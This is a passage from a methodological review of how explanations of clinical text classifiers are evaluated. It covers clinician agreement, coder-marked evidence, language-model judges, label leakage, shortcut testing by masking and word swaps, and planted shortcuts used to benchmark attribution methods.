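If the 49 words were a random sample, the 95% confidence intervals for the correlations would run from about 0.35 to 0.74 for BioClinicalBERT and from about −0.16 to 0.39 for the boosted trees. A gap that large between the two models is unlikely to be pure chance. In the published ranks, BioClinicalBERT's correlation with the clinicians is about 0.55 among the 25 words they ranked highest and about 0.16 among the other 24. So the model's scores separate diseases from filler such as "mg" and "tablet", and they also partly match the clinicians' ranking of the serious words.

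But the researchers chose the words with advice from professionals, and the list doesn't include "and", "with" or "no", the words that made the BioBERT length-of-stay results hard to interpret. The comparison therefore could not have detected a model that relied on them.

The word-swap score may also suit BioClinicalBERT better than it suits the boosted trees. Boosted trees change their output only when a count crosses a threshold, and swapping one occurrence of a word often leaves the count on the same side. The boosted trees' published scores for "prematurity", "arthritis" and "mother" are 0.000249, 0.000248 and 0.000248. Ranks that depend on the sixth decimal place are probably mostly noise, which would lower their correlation with any other ranking.

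Disagreement with clinicians does not prove that a word is spurious either. The boosted trees, for example, rank "expired" first. In hospital notes, this word usually means that the patient died and so cannot return to the hospital. Cao and colleagues do not mention excluding such patients, so "expired" may be an excellent predictor in these data, although it would be useless for deciding who needs help after discharge.

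The test at the second hospital is the weakest part of the argument. It compares only two models, so even if agreement with clinicians had no effect, the model that agrees more would have an even chance of losing less accuracy. The models also differ in pretraining and in their use of word order, and either difference could explain the smaller drop. Comparing, say, 20 fine-tuned versions of BioClinicalBERT would be more informative, because they would differ in little except what they had learned.

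### One radiologist and ten kinds of brain scan

Talebi, Tong and colleagues (2024) collected ratings for each class separately in *Exploring the performance and explainability of fine-tuned BERT models*. When a doctor orders an MRI scan of the head, a radiologist reads the stated reason and picks a protocol, a set of images suited to the question. The researchers fine-tuned four models (BERT, RoBERTa, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT) to choose among ten protocols, using about 88,000 orders. F1 scores ranged from 0.89 for BERT and RoBERTa to 0.92 for BioBERT.

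They used integrated gradients to score the words in each order. For each protocol, they averaged each word's scores over all orders, dropped words found in fewer than three orders, and kept the five words with the highest averages. One radiologist rated words for the same protocols, giving 1 for a strong influence on the choice of protocol, 0.5 for a slight influence and 0 for none.

Talebi and colleagues also ran a deletion test. Erasing the most important words lowered BERT's F1 score from 0.89 to 0.62, while erasing the least important lowered it only to 0.86. The scores are therefore informative about the model. However, the test covered only scores within single orders, whereas the comparison with the radiologist used scores averaged over a whole protocol.

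Many of the words that scored highly for BERT were also important to the radiologist, including "visualase", a laser treatment for epilepsy, for the seizure protocol. For brain tumours, "rule" and "date" also scored highly, which Talebi and colleagues attribute to bias. "Rule" probably comes from "rule out", a stock phrase in scan orders. It could still be informative if doctors use the phrase more often for some suspected conditions than for others.

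For seizures, BERT's list lacked anatomical terms that the radiologist considered important, such as the hippocampus and the temporal lobe. For strokes, it lacked symptom words and "cva" (cerebrovascular accident, or stroke). The researchers conclude that BERT failed to recognise these terms. Absence from the top five is weak evidence for that, because the model may still use a word moderately, or strongly in a few orders. The researchers had also expanded acronyms before training, so "cva" may have been rare in the model's input.

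Reading individual orders also showed that in 15% of BERT's errors, the model had not taken proper account of the patient's age. In one order, it chose the seizure protocol and ignored the age, although seizures that begin after 50 often come from a tumour. A list of the top words would not reveal this omission, even if every word on it were medical.

The main limitation is that only one radiologist provided ratings, as Talebi and colleagues acknowledge. Without a second radiologist's ratings, we cannot tell whether BERT differs from radiologists in general or only from this one.

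### Evidence marked by professional coders

The largest public collection of marked notes comes from medical billing, where professional coders read a patient's record and assign codes for diagnoses and procedures. For *MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023), coders also highlighted the words in MIMIC-III records that justified each code. One team marked 302 hospital stays, highlighting only enough evidence to justify each code. Another team marked 52 of the same stays and tried to highlight all the evidence. Together they produced about 9,500 highlights, averaging about two tokens each.

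Before starting, each team's two coders marked the same three records independently. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored 0.53 for sufficient evidence and 0.24 for complete evidence. They often highlighted the same fact in different places or disagreed about whether to assign an optional code. After they reviewed each other's work and a supervisor settled the remaining disputes, agreement rose to 0.97 and 0.96. The scores from before this review are the fairer comparison for a model, whose answers are not revised through discussion.

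Cheng and colleagues measure overlap in several ways. Suppose a coder highlights "peptic ulcer disease" and the model highlights only "peptic". Token-level precision is 1 and recall is 1/3, so F1 is 0.5. The exact-phrase score is 0. Each measure also has a version that ignores position, so a model gets credit for finding "asthma" on a different page from the coder. Ignoring position is fairer when coders stop at the first sufficient mention, but it can give a model credit for highlighting "hr" meaning hour when the coder marked "hr" meaning heart rate.

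The table shows F1 scores, in percent, for the attention weights of a neural network that assigns codes. In one version, the researchers also trained the attention weights to match the coders' highlights.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Trained on highlights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens | 36.2 | 43.0 |
| Tokens, any position | 47.7 | 56.8 |
| Exact phrases | 25.3 | 27.8 |
| Exact phrases, any position | 34.9 | 39.2 |

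Most of the exact matches were single words. In a sample of 50 highlights, the trained model reproduced 30 of 33 single-word highlights but only 3 of 17 longer ones.

*The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models and used categories that are easier to interpret. A match is exact if the model's evidence and the highlights contain identical tokens. It is proximate if every highlight shares at least one token with the model's evidence and any extra tokens lie within ten tokens of a highlight. The best model found at least one correct token in about 80% of cases. When there was no match by position, two of the researchers compared the words themselves and judged that about half of the pairs meant the same thing.

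These figures cover 586 cases, but the best model assigned the code in only 374 of them. In the other 212, the scores show which words came closest to supporting a code that the model had rejected, so the overlap in those cases is little evidence of why the model answered as it did.

### Does the evidence just repeat the name of the code?

Each code has an official description, such as "Essential (primary) hypertension". If coders mostly highlighted the words of the description, a simple text search could do the highlighting. Beckh and colleagues reduced words to their basic forms and calculated the share of each description's words that appeared in the highlighted evidence. By this measure, "hypertension" covers one of the three words in the example, and the abbreviation "HTN" covers none.

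For most codes, the typical overlap was close to zero. A smaller group, including snoring and pericardial effusion (fluid around the heart), had a strong overlap. Evidence can be easy to find even when the overlap is low. Coders marked evidence for hypertension 133 times, but the highlights contained only eight different wordings, so a short list of synonyms would cover them all. The 20 highlights for past smoking had 19 wordings, including "the distant past", which makes sense only next to the words about smoking.

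Experts can therefore credit a model for words that no dictionary would connect with the diagnosis. Beckh and colleagues found that models sometimes highlighted a drug as well as the disease, such as "acyclovir" along with "shingles". Both words would pass a dictionary check as medical terms, but an expert might question the drug, because doctors use many drugs for more than one condition and a prescription does not establish a diagnosis.

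Coding also suits this approach unusually well, because the rules require each code to have support in the record, and annotators can mark that support. Nobody can mark the evidence for a prediction such as a nine-day hospital stay with the same authority.

### Language models as judges

Expert time is expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models for part of the judging. The most limited use is deciding whether two phrases mean the same thing. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (*From Documents to Spans*, 2026) trained a generative model with 8 billion parameters to write out its evidence before each code. On the MDACE records, 74.5% of its evidence overlapped at least partly with the coders' highlights. For 54.2%, the overlap was more than half, measured as shared tokens divided by all tokens in either phrase. When GPT-5.1 matched the phrases by meaning, the F1 score was 71.9%.

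Zhang and colleagues also used a language model to check whether short phrases in their training data supported the codes attached to them. Human reviewers agreed with the model on 96.8% of 4,645 phrases. However, the researchers had already rejected or rewritten every phrase that failed the model's check, so the reviewers may have seen only phrases it had approved. If so, people also approved nearly all of those phrases, but the result doesn't show whether the model reliably rejects bad ones.

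A model can also stand in for a particular expert. In *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021) trained a small classifier on one clinician's ratings of text snippets from an earlier study, to predict whether that clinician would call a new snippet informative. It was right 67.2% of the time. The classifier labelled 65 of 99 snippets from their own method as informative, compared with 48 for the next best method. When they allowed for the classifier's uncertainty, the ranges were 39 to 59 and 34 to 52, which overlap considerably.

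The most ambitious approach is to ask a chatbot whether the important words make clinical sense. In *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*, Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) studied a classifier that detects cognitive impairment from text descriptions of patients' test results and personal details. They used three variants of a scoring method. Two used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the classifier's internal activity as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each variant, they gave ChatGPT-5.1 the top-scoring 50% of tokens and asked it to interpret them.

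With two classes, the chatbot identified the impaired group from all three variants. It described the tokens from the variant without the autoencoder as artefacts, such as counts of instructions, but found coherent signs of cognitive decline in the other two. With three classes, it could not identify the impaired patients from the variant without the autoencoder. Mamalakis and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder makes the scores easier to interpret clinically.

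The experiment supports only the narrower claim that the chatbot found two of the token lists easier to interpret. The files also contained the full text of each description, so the chatbot could have identified the impaired group partly from that. Half of all tokens is also a lot to include, because even a random half of a text about memory tests would still mention memory tests. The researchers report no test with randomly chosen tokens and no comparison with clinicians, whom they plan to involve in later work. If the chatbot has learned what dementia reports usually contain, it may simply favour lists that resemble one.

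Before relying on such a judge, researchers could have clinicians rate a few hundred lists, including random and deliberately misleading ones, and measure how often the judge agrees with them, separately for good and bad lists.

### When the experts approve of the wrong explanation

The main objection to all these comparisons is that experts' approval measures plausibility, not faithfulness. The earlier study behind Wood-Doughty and colleagues' classifier shows how much the two can differ. In that study, Mullenbach and colleagues showed a clinician snippets from several sources. The clinician called 46 of 100 snippets informative when they were selected using the attention of a neural network that assigns codes, and 48 when they were selected without using the network, by picking the text most similar to the code's description.

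Training on expert highlights makes the problem worse. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, it brought the attention weights closer to the coders' highlights but hardly changed how accurately the model assigned codes, so the explanations may have improved while the decisions stayed much the same. Zhang and colleagues' model also learned from marked evidence. The evidence it writes could match the coders' even if the code it then assigns depends on other parts of the record.

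Agreement with clinicians is much more informative if the scores have already passed tests on the model itself. Talebi and colleagues' deletion test gives some evidence that the words shared by BERT and the radiologist affect the model's output. The word-swap score provides stronger evidence because it directly measures a change in that output.

Comparing two models with the same scoring method also helps show whether the scores depend on the model. If they didn't, both models would get the same scores and therefore the same agreement with clinicians. In Cao and colleagues' study, agreement was 0.575 for one model and 0.126 for the other, so the difference must come from the models or from how well the method suits each of them.

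A blind comparison would address the objection more directly. Clinicians could rate a mix of highlights from the real model, highlights from a model trained on shuffled labels, and random medical words from the same notes, without knowing the source of each. If all three got similar ratings, the clinicians' approval would reflect the vocabulary of the notes and not what the model had learned.

Disagreement is useful even without such controls, as long as the clinicians aren't assumed to be right. BioClinicalBERT's low rank for "diabetes" could mean that the model gives too little weight to an important illness, or that "insulin" elsewhere in the note already supplies the information. The score for "date" could be a harmless effect of the averaging, or a sign that the model has learned how one hospital fills in its forms. The ratings help identify words worth investigating, but further experiments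 on the model are needed to establish which explanation is right.

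## Testing whether a suspicious word is a shortcut

Clinicians can say which high-scoring words look out of place, but a word that looks odd may still be good evidence, and a medical term may be bad evidence. Any of these four words could appear near the top of a list of scores:

| Word in the record | What the model predicts | In a medical dictionary? | Fair evidence? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
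| "pneumonia" | Length of stay, from a first-day note | Yes | Yes |
| "palliative" | Death in hospital, from the records of the whole stay | Yes | No |
| "weeks", in "born at 25 weeks" | A newborn's length of stay | No | Yes |
| "Site", in "Site: North" | Death in hospital, from an admission note | No | No |

A dictionary check gives the right answer for "pneumonia" and "Site". It wrongly accepts "palliative", which may record a decision staff made once they expected the patient to die. It wrongly rejects "no" and "weeks", the latter of which helps show how early the baby was born.

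"Site" is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the outcome in the available data but is not the evidence the model is meant to use. If a hospital group sends its sickest patients to the North site, the site line predicts death well until the group changes that policy. "Palliative" is an example of leakage. It reveals the outcome because somebody wrote it when the outcome was already known or planned.

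### Medical words that give the outcome away

Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, measured how much leakage can inflate a result. They predicted death in hospital for 422,534 admissions in MIMIC-IV from diagnosis codes alone, without vital signs, laboratory results or notes. Logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.976, better than published models that also used the rest of the record. But coders finalise these codes only after the patient has left or died. The codes with the highest odds ratios included cardiac arrest (220), brain death (113) and palliative care (98). All three would pass a dictionary check. Of 92 published MIMIC studies that predicted an outcome of the same hospital stay, 37 used diagnosis codes from that stay.

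Notes leak the outcome in the same way. Van Aken and colleagues had to filter phrases like "patient deceased" out of text meant to describe admission. *From Sentiment to Signal*, which discusses the emotional tone of intensive-care notes, warns about mentions of comfort care, family meetings and bereavement support. It recommends checking that staff wrote every note before the moment of prediction, and repeating the analysis without the last 24 hours of each stay, then without the last 48. However, removing those hours may also remove the most useful warning signs.

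Some leaks are less obvious. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* gives the example of antibiotics that a doctor starts for sepsis. If the model is meant to warn staff before they recognise sepsis, a mention of the antibiotics is a leak because it shows that a doctor already suspects it. The same mention is fair evidence if the model is meant to predict which treated patients will recover.

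A word can be a shortcut even if it was written before the outcome. *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Mortality Prediction* describes a model for choosing dementia patients who should receive palliative care earlier. The top-ranked group of words for predicting death within two years included "hospice", "comfort" and "palliative". Staff wrote these words before the patient died, so filtering notes by date would not remove them. But a model that relies on them may mostly find patients whose doctors have already thought of palliative care.

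### From a suspicion to an experiment

Suppose that "tomorrow" scores high in a model that predicts whether a surgical patient will go home the next day. It might come from "home tomorrow", which is a plan, or from "repeat scan tomorrow", which is not. The suspicion can be tested in stages:

1. Find patients whose notes contain "tomorrow" but who stayed longer, and count how often the model wrongly predicts discharge. Compare this with patients who also stayed but whose notes lack the word.
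2. Edit the word out of individual notes and measure how the prediction changes.
3. Mask the word in the training notes and train a new model.
4. Test both models on notes where the cue no longer helps.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the first two stages for general text. A language model proposes possible shortcuts as small programs that check whether a text has a certain pattern. After statistical filtering, a second program edits each pattern out while keeping the meaning, and the researchers measure

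Δ = P(suspected class | edited text) − P(suspected class | original text).

A clearly negative average shows that the classifier relies on the pattern. The first stage cannot show this by itself, because notes containing "tomorrow" may also describe healthier patients.

A correlation in the data is also not enough to show that a model uses a word as a shortcut. In a dataset of sentence pairs, "never" is associated with the label "contradiction" (odds ratio 2.86), but a model trained on those pairs may not use it. Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed 9 of 10 candidate patterns for BERT but only 6 for RoBERTa, a similar encoder trained on the same pairs. On film reviews they confirmed none, and retraining to remove the candidates did not help.

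Rewording a suspicious phrase works better as a test for a formatting quirk than for leakage. Changing "home tomorrow" to "home in the morning" removes the suspicious word but leaves the discharge plan in the note. To test for leakage, the edit has to remove the plan itself, including any paraphrase.

The last stage is the easiest to skip. These invented AUCs show why it matters:

| Model | Test notes as written | Test notes without discharge plans |
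| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Retrained on masked notes | 0.84 | 0.83 |

On the notes as written, masking seems to have made the model worse. When the plans are removed from the notes, the retrained model is clearly better, so the original's advantage came from the plans. If the retrained model's score also fell to 0.75, the model would probably still be relying on the plans.

### Auditing a discharge model

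Cho and colleagues carried out most of this procedure on their BioClinicalBERT model, which predicts next-day discharge after spine surgery. The data came from one academic centre, where 22% of the patients went home the next day. They first trained the model without removing any discharge-related words, then computed SHAP scores on the training notes.

They masked a token if it both had one of the highest mean absolute scores and was on a list they had prepared of discharge-related terms, such as "discharge", "dc", "home" and "tomorrow". They then retrained the same kind of model on the masked notes. In their example, "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled" loses only "tomorrow", so a reader could still guess the plan.

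| Model | AUC | Area under precision-recall curve | Precision | Recall | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original notes | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.093 |
| Masked training notes | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.071 |
| Structured data, no notes | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.042 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Masking improved the Brier score but made the model slightly worse at ranking patients, as measured by AUC. Of every 100 patients who went home the next day, the model identified 57 after masking, down from 68, but its positive predictions were right more often. The discharge words lost much of their importance, and descriptions of the patient's condition gained some. Cho and colleagues consider the lower AUC acceptable because the model relies less on leaked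 plans.

That may be right, but the result has another possible explanation. In the training notes, a mask token replaced "discharge" or "tomorrow", so the model could have learned that the mask itself predicts going home. The test notes were not masked, so a model that relied on this cue would predict fewer discharges, which is what happened. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that mask tokens can become signals and that they did not try masking random words for comparison. Masking random words at the same rate in both groups of patients would show how much of the change comes from masking in general.

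Leaving the test notes unmasked also means that both models were tested on text that still contained the discharge plans, so the study has results for only the first column of the invented table above.

The choice of notes may also have introduced a leak. For patients who went home the next day, Cho and colleagues kept only notes from the day of surgery. For the others, they removed notes from the day before discharge onwards, which could leave several days of notes for someone who stayed a week. A phrase like "postoperative day 3" would then rule out a next-day discharge. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* lists different time windows for positive and negative cases as a common source of leakage. However, Cho and colleagues also describe their input as notes from the day of surgery, so the later notes may have been dropped.

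A companion paper by the same team, *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (Cho, Sutari and colleagues, 2026), reported a more drastic effect. Its models combined word counts from the notes with structured data. Before masking, the best model identified 51 of 70 next-day discharges. After masking, all three tree-based models predicted no next-day discharges, although they still ranked patients well. The researchers suggest that the mask may have hidden legitimate signs of recovery.

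However, the results before and after masking do not seem to describe the same mix of patients. In the first set, 70 of 313 patients (22%) went home the next day. In the second, a model that predicted no discharges was right about 96% of the time, so only about 4% of patients can have gone home. The Brier score fell from 0.09 to 0.02, but a lower discharge rate can reduce the score by itself. Predicting the average discharge rate p for every patient gives a score of p(1 − p), which is 0.17 when p is 22% and 0.04 when p is 4%. Most of the apparent improvement could therefore come from the change in patients.

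### Line breaks and blanked-out names

Cho and colleagues could mask only words that were on their list. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, searched inside the model for cues that nobody would put on such a list, such as line breaks, list markers and the placeholders that replace patients' names. The underscores that Miok and colleagues found among their important tokens are probably such placeholders.

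Like Mamalakis and colleagues, they used a sparse autoencoder. At each token, a layer of ClinicalBERT produces a list of 768 numbers, h, and any one of these numbers can reflect many unrelated things. The autoencoder learns to rebuild h from a much larger set of features:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₈₁₉₂d₈₁₉₂.

Each d is a fixed direction, a list of 768 numbers, and each z is the strength of that feature at this token. Only 64 of the strengths can be nonzero at once, which encourages each feature to stand for something specific, such as kidney failure or the end of a line.

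To find out what each feature represented, Mu and Chen gave a language model the ten passages where that feature was strongest. They did this three times per feature and called the feature an artefact only if all three answers described it as formatting or de-identification, with no relation to mortality. They then subtracted the artefacts' contributions from h and fine-tuned the layers above. For example, if h contains 3 times the line-break direction plus 2 times the kidney-failure direction, the subtraction removes only the line-break part.

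The task was to predict death within 30 days of leaving hospital, using 49,832 discharge notes from MIMIC-IV. These are the results for one version of the autoencoder at layer 11:

| Method | AUC | Area under precision-recall curve | F1, cut-off 0.5 | F1, tuned cut-off | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.832 | 0.231 | 0.260 | 0.294 | 0.091 |
| Artefacts deleted from the text | 0.855 | 0.245 | 0.247 | 0.300 | 0.125 |
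| Artefact features subtracted | 0.858 | 0.246 | 0.296 | 0.300 | 0.088 |

Subtracting the features improved the ranking of patients, but the simpler method of deleting the artefacts from the text did almost as well. Deletion was less consistent at other layers and with a second encoder.

In eight comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning, AUC improved significantly in four and F1 at the fixed cut-off in five. When each model used its own best cut-off, F1 did not improve significantly in any comparison. Part of the benefit is therefore a shift in the size of the probabilities, which an analyst could also correct afterwards. The probabilities remained poor. About 3.6% of the test patients died, so assigning everyone a 3.6% risk would give a Brier score of 0.035, better than any model in the study. The models probably scored worse because training gave extra weight to the rare deaths, which pushes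 predicted risks up.

In a control by Mu and Chen, blocking artefact features improved performance, while blocking the same number of mortality-related features reduced it. This supports their interpretation because it shows that the gain did not come from removing just any features.

The evidence that the model will work better elsewhere is weaker. On MIMIC-III, which has older notes and different templates, the AUC rose from 0.826 to 0.842. The gain was smaller than on MIMIC-IV, though a model that no longer relies on local formatting might be expected to gain more on unfamiliar notes. Both databases also come from the same hospital, and each model was trained with only one random seed. Clinicians did not check the artefact labels, and some formatting may be informative. For example, list markers could reflect the number of drugs a patient takes.

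The remaining features included "palliative care", which raised the predicted risk, and walking independently, which lowered it. "Palliative care" may reflect a doctor's forecast more than the patient's condition. It does not leak future information here, because the discharge note already exists when the model makes its prediction.

### Swapping the patient's gender

If a feature should make no difference to the answer, an analyst can change it and count how many predictions change. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B, a generative model. They prompted it to decide from discharge summaries whether patients had each of 16 diseases, and the prompt stated the patient's gender after the note. Changing that one word changed the answer for 9.7% of notes for gout, 35.1% for diabetes and 53.5% for hypertension.

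The test measures the model's behaviour directly, without importance scores. But the researchers did not change the note, which could still say "he" or "Mrs". One of the two prompts would then contradict the note, and the model may have been reacting to the contradiction. Changing every gendered word in the note as well would avoid this.

The figures also need a control, because a low-confidence answer may change after any small edit. An analyst could add an irrelevant sentence, such as "The patient has brown hair", and count how many answers change. If 20% of answers changed after that sentence and 25% after a gender swap, little of the effect would be specific to gender. Sakib and colleagues report no such control.

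The correction compares the model's preference for "yes" or "no" at an early and a late layer, then strengthens the preference, opposes it or leaves it unchanged. Across all diseases, it reduced the share of answers that changed with the stated gender from 25.1% to 21.5%. Rewording the prompt without the correction gave 21.2%, so the wording affected the measurement about as much as the correction did. The correction made a larger difference for hypertension, but 38.0% of those answers still depended on the stated gender.

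When the model judged whether a patient used drugs, removing mentions of alcohol and smoking from the notes changed 31.7% of its answers, or 16.8% after the correction.

### Planting a shortcut with a known answer

Nobody knows every shortcut in real notes, so it is hard to tell whether a scoring method has missed one. Researchers can solve this by planting a shortcut themselves.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used film reviews. They put one actor's name into some positive training reviews and another's into some negative ones, then trained GPT-2, an early generative model, to classify the reviews. The names appeared in only about 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews. To confirm that the model had learned the shortcut, they swapped names in the test reviews:

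| True class | Original actor | Actor planted in positive reviews | Actor planted in negative reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 84.1% correct | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% correct | 33.4% | 87.4% |

A misleading name lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points on average. When names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review with a misleading name. Accuracy still fell by 4 points when names appeared in 0.1% of the training reviews and only 80% of those reviews were in the matching class.

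Eshuijs and colleagues then checked whether importance scores were higher for planted names than for random ones. LIME separated the two groups better than integrated gradients did. A new method, which traces how certain attention heads move information about the class from each token, separated them as well as LIME did and left a wider gap between their scores. Switching off those heads reduced the average loss of accuracy from 30 points to 6.

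The comparison covered only the names, so it does not show whether a reader would notice an actor's name among all the other words in a review. Eshuijs and colleagues also cite earlier work by Bastings and colleagues, in which a method's success depended on its settings and the type of shortcut, so a good result for names is weak evidence that a method would work for formatting.

An analyst could run the same test on a length-of-stay model by adding a meaningless line, such as "Form 7B", to a small share of long-stay patients' notes. Rare shortcuts would be a hard test for MIND because its penalty favours common words.

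*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) describes a test of models that combine images with text, in which a planted "Site:" line raised the text's share of the importance from 41.2% to 72.9%. An automatic check for unusual shares flagged 73.8% of the cases with text shortcuts and raised no false alarms. But the check compares each case with a reference population, so it will miss a shortcut that appears in every note in a hospital, because the reference will contain it too.

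### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

All these tests are easier when the analyst knows what to look for. To study what happens when the analyst doesn't, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image classifiers to rely on a planted hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. When an image contained the tag, the importance maps usually highlighted it. But the maps also gave it importance for models that did not rely on it, which could cause a false alarm. For images without the tag, the maps gave little sign of a problem with the model. The blur was hard to detect even when the researchers knew about it.

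They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only some participants knew that there might be a shortcut. Those who did not know gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with importance maps, and they gave the sound model 4 in both cases. The maps made them somewhat more cautious about the faulty model, but not enough to reject it. Among participants who knew about possible shortcuts, the median for the faulty model fell to 2 only with a different method, which tests concepts that the user names in advance.

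*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. Shortcuts may also be easier to spot in text than in images, because a list of words can plainly show "Site" or "tomorrow", whereas a blur has no obvious outline. Ramadan and colleagues found an unexpected cue in a similar way when a superficial injury to the cornea ranked as the 17th most important code in one of their models. They suggest this is because staff record such minor problems when a patient is stable. If so, the code should lower the predicted risk, but the importance measure has no sign and does not show whether it did.

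Cho and colleagues could not have made such a discovery in their audit, because they ignored every high-scoring token not on the prepared list. Filters that remove short tokens, numbers and punctuation also hide any shortcuts among them. An analyst searching for unknown shortcuts should therefore start with the unfiltered scores, including those for line breaks and brackets.

A language model can extend the search by proposing patterns to check. The one in Ravuru and Srivastava's system does this without seeing the labels, and it rediscovered two shortcuts in the sentence-pair data: negation and words shared by both sentences. Researchers had written about both for years, so the model may have learned about them in training. A more convincing test would be to plant an unfamiliar shortcut in clinical notes and have someone who does not know about it run the search.
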